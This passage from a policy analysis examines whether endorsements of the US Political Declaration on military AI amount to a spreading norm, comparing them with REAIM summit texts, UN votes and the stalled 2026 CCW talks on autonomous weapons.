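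American officials once encouraged states to both endorse the Declaration and seek a binding agreement. When Kimball and Giacomo asked Stewart in 2024 whether the two were compatible, she said she saw the various efforts as “consistent” and that the United States had supported the Austrian resolution. The United States voted against Austria's resolution in 2025, so endorsers that want a treaty now have to pursue it despite US opposition.

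## Does the count show that norms for military AI are spreading?

In 1998, the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink set out what is now the standard account of how norms spread. They define a norm as a standard of behaviour that states expect of one another, whether or not it is law. At first, a few committed people and governments argue for a new standard and slowly win over other states, usually with help from movements inside each country. If enough states accept it, a norm cascade begins. Other governments then adopt the standard quickly, even without domestic pressure, because others have done so and they want to be thought respectable. Eventually the norm becomes so ordinary that officials follow it without discussion.

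Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively proposed that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted it, and that the tipping point also depends on which states adopt it. Some states are critical, meaning that the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. A country that neither makes nor uses landmines, for example, is not critical to a ban on landmines.

A third of the UN's 193 members is 65 states, so the Declaration is seven short, or eight without Kosovo. Seven more endorsements would not by themselves trigger wider adoption. The one-third rule is based on a handful of cases, and Finnemore and Sikkink said that nobody could predict the exact number of states needed.

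The timing of endorsements is better evidence than the count. In a cascade, peer pressure makes states join faster as the total grows. The Declaration instead gained most of its endorsers at its relaunch, and new endorsements then slowed to a halt. A diplomatic campaign that signed up friendly states first would produce this pattern.

The critical states for military AI are presumably the ones that build and use most of it. The United States, Britain, France, South Korea and Israel have endorsed the Declaration, but China, Russia and India have not. Finnemore and Sikkink do not require unanimity, and the landmine norm spread even though the United States refused to join the treaty. The absences matter less for measures such as proper software testing, which benefits an army whatever its rivals do. They matter more when precautions take time. In Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration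 on AI use in military* (2026), the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a “prisoner's dilemma” in which governments want responsible limits but fear limiting themselves while their adversaries do not.

### Why the landmine comparison breaks down

In May 1997, about 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel mines, close to the number that have now endorsed the Declaration. That December, more than 120 governments signed a treaty banning the mines, whereas the Declaration's recorded total has not changed in two years.

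Unlike the Declaration, a mine ban is easy to understand, and violations are easy to see. A government either keeps mines or destroys them, and campaigners can photograph the victims. Finnemore and Sikkink thought that clear rules help a cascade because they settle what counts as a violation, which lets other states coordinate their disapproval. The Declaration leaves each government to judge what is "appropriate", and other states can't easily shame an army for inappropriate testing when nobody outside the army has seen the tests.

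The Declaration also had very different sponsors from the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Petrova, a political scientist in Barcelona, argues that non-governmental organisations and a group of leading states engineered the cascades of support for those treaties. She also argues that new norms can spread because great powers oppose them. The United States, a great power, wrote the Declaration and recruited its supporters, and the campaigners who might have promoted it objected to it on the first day.

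Someone also has to keep working on the norms after governments sign. The Red Cross did this for the first Geneva Convention by helping states teach the rules to their soldiers and collecting information about violations. The Declaration's working groups might have taken on a similar role if American interest had lasted.

### How 58 compares with other counts

Governments have supported several other texts on military AI and the conduct of war. The totals look very different, but less so after accounting for what each form of support requires of a state.

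| Text or act | States | What the act costs |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | About 60 | Very little: most points recognise or invite something |
| The Declaration, November 2024 | 58 | A public promise to implement ten measures, with no outside check |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Just over 60 | Support for 20 broad actions, with little on how to carry them out |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, 2026 | 35 at the summit, 45 later | Support for 20 principles, some of them more concrete |
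| UN resolution 80/58 on military AI, December 2025 | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | Agreement to three days of informal talks |
| UN resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining | A call to finish a draft “with a view to future negotiations” |
| Joint statement in the CCW expert group | 42 in 2025, 47 in 2026 | A stated readiness to negotiate, perhaps towards binding rules |
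| Declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, 2022 | 83 | A promise to restrict their use in towns, as appropriate, to avoid civilian harm |
| Safe Schools Declaration, 2015 | 123 | A promise to protect schools and limit military use of them |

The UN totals are nearly three times the Declaration's, but a delegation in New York has to respond when a vote is called, and voting yes requires almost nothing of it. Endorsing the Declaration requires a ministry to take the initiative. The two older declarations are a fairer comparison because both are voluntary and concern what soldiers do. They have more endorsements, even though their commitments are harder to meet. However, coalitions of campaigners kept asking governments to join them, and the Safe Schools Declaration's 123 endorsements came over more than a decade.

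Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 76 states that support negotiations on autonomous weapons based on the expert group's draft. The organisation, which monitors government positions for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, added up individual and group statements made over more than a year. Only 47 states backed the joint statement that Brazil delivered in September 2026. Seventy of the 76 states are parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and they make up a majority of its members. The organisation also counts 130 states that have at some point supported a binding instrument in general terms.

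### The fall in support at A Coruña

The third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, is the nearest thing to a repeat measurement. Of the 85 states attending, 35 endorsed its outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, at the summit. Three weeks later, RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, gave the total as 40. The undated list in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names. Final support was therefore higher than first reported, but still well below the 60 or so endorsements at each of the earlier summits.

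The text was the first REAIM document that neither the United States nor China endorsed. China had already declined to endorse the 2024 *Blueprint for Action*, mainly because of its wording on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

Dawn reported that several attendees blamed the low total on uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. For instance, the new text encourages clear chains of command and, where security allows, sharing information on national oversight. RSIS adds that the summit lost momentum because it was postponed. It rejects the idea that a rival UN process drew states away, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both.

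With only one summit as evidence, it is hard to tell these explanations apart, though the names on the list are more informative than the total. At least 34 of the 45 states on the A Coruña list were on the Declaration's list in November 2023, so largely the same group of states endorsed both texts. About a quarter of the 46 governments on that 2023 list are missing from the A Coruña list, including the United States, Slovakia and all three Baltic states. Those absences fit the explanation about transatlantic tension fairly well, since the Baltic states have strong reasons not to annoy Washington, though none of them has given that as its reason.

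Pakistan is on the A Coruña list too, although it had told the UN that initiatives outside the UN lack legitimacy. It may therefore have stayed out of the Declaration as much because the United States wrote the text as because it was written outside the UN.

### Does endorsement predict conduct?

The vote on resolution 80/58 is a rough test of whether the count reflects support for norms on military AI, because the resolution covered the same subject as the Declaration and asked only for more discussion. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. Of these, Israel and the United States have endorsed the Declaration, which the United States wrote. Pakistan, which has not endorsed the Declaration, co-sponsored the resolution.

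Almost every state voted yes, so the vote doesn't distinguish endorsers from other states very well. None of the five states that abstained is known to have endorsed, which counts slightly in the Declaration's favour. On resolution 80/57, Türkiye, another endorser, abstained, while the United States and Israel again voted no. A year earlier, the United States had supported the equivalent resolution and Israel had abstained. Bruun and colleagues attribute the shift partly to the change of American administration, and also to wider tensions and objections to the wording. Support elsewhere has barely changed. In autumn 2026, 163 states voted yes (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), one fewer than in December 2025, and votes on the same text in committee and in the full Assembly often differ by more than that.

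A vote against a UN resolution is also poor evidence that a state rejects the practice the resolution addresses. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed or abstained on a 2025 resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France were among them, though all three have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. The American vote on 80/58 is consistent with the administration's stated hostility to UN control of AI, and little can be inferred from it about whether the Pentagon tests its software.

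How armies behave would be a better test than the number of endorsements, but there is almost no evidence to examine. Endorsers promised to release information, but none appears to have published an account of how it carried out the ten measures, and no government is known to have cited the Declaration as its reason for changing a policy. The closest thing to such evidence is the good practice that Austria and Germany have been collecting for the oversight group, which is preparation for implementing the measures.

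The lack of visible change is weak evidence that nothing changed. Defence ministries revise their rules without explaining why, and some may have used the Declaration in internal arguments that will never become public. But even a visible change would be hard to attribute to the Declaration, because NATO members had already agreed principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, covering lawfulness, accountability, traceability, reliability, bias and the ability to switch a system off. Singapore also had its own principles that year. A convincing case would be a state that had no policy on military AI, endorsed the Declaration, and then issued a policy based on its ten measures. Malawi, Liberia or the Dominican Republic could have been such a case, but they are among the endorsers that have published least.

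### The case for a voluntary text, and the case against

Supporters credit the Declaration with giving armed forces a common vocabulary, and this claim has some support. Bruun and colleagues report that when the UN Secretary-General collected views in 2025, many states asked for well-defined uses, less bias, traceability and attention to a system's whole life cycle. The Declaration includes nearly all of this, but so, for the most part, did earlier American and NATO principles. The Declaration may therefore have spread the vocabulary, or it may have adopted it while others were doing the same.

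The argument from practical help is better. A small defence ministry with no AI specialists gains much more from being shown how to test rigorously than from being told to do it. RSIS points out that the A Coruña text leaves out two proposals from REAIM's expert commission, for a permanent dialogue and for a central network of experts to help states build capacity. The Declaration's plenary and working groups were a modest version of both, but they seem to have stopped meeting, so the prospect of help is not much of a reason to endorse now.

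Supporters also describe the Declaration as a first step toward firmer commitments. Endorsers promised to refine its measures and add new ones, but in three years they have not done so. The drop in support at A Coruña suggests that firmer commitments are harder to agree on than the Declaration was, at least if Afina is right about why some governments held back.

Critics say the text is too weak to matter. Defenders usually reply that a stronger one would have attracted fewer states. The outcome at A Coruña gives that reply some support, but the declaration on explosive weapons is more demanding and still has 83 endorsers. Critics also say that nobody can verify compliance. A treaty would have the same problem, though it could oblige governments to report on their legal reviews and answer questions from other parties.

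The most serious charge against voluntary texts is that they substitute for binding law, letting governments look active while avoiding it. This seems wrong for many endorsers, since they also support negotiations on autonomous weapons. The charge is stronger against the United States, which offered the Declaration while opposing a treaty. But American officials opposed a treaty before the Declaration existed and still oppose one now that they have stopped promoting it, so they do not seem to need the Declaration as an excuse.

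### What happened to the binding route in November 2026

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held their seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what would follow the expert group's expiring mandate. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to move towards a binding instrument with “clear prohibitions and restrictions” (Deen 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of such an instrument by the middle of the week (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

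The conference decides by consensus, which in practice gives every party a veto. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the text shrank. Løvold favours a treaty and writes as a critic of both governments, but the sequence of drafts is specific:

- Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states wanted to finish within a year.
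- By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts in square brackets, the mark for wording still in dispute. One alternative replaced “negotiate” with “consider and formulate”.
- On Friday the proposal became a “framework protocol”, a term that hardly anyone in the room seemed able to explain.
- At about two on Saturday morning, the draft was to negotiate “an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions”, with its legal force left open. Russia reportedly objected to the word “negotiate” and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions.
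- By half past three, both were gone. The parties agreed to “elaborate, by consensus, an instrument”.

AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise attributes the weak result, which it describes as two more years of discussion, to Russian opposition. The instrument could still become a binding protocol, but Russia or the United States can block that at a later meeting.

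Defenders of the Declaration can take some comfort from this result, since their voluntary text exists and has 58 endorsers. The result also weakens the argument that the Declaration is holding back a treaty, because the veto was enough to block one. States still have options besides voluntary texts. Bruun and colleagues noted before the conference that states could take the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, or negotiate outside the UN, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Løvold thinks governments that are serious about the problem will now have to negotiate elsewhere.

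If Petrova is right, Russian and American opposition would not prevent such a treaty from succeeding and might help its sponsors rally support. A cascade looks more likely to start with that treaty than with the State Department's list of endorsing states. But the treaty would cover only autonomous weapons, so armies would still have no new rules for software that sorts intelligence or recommends targets to an officer.
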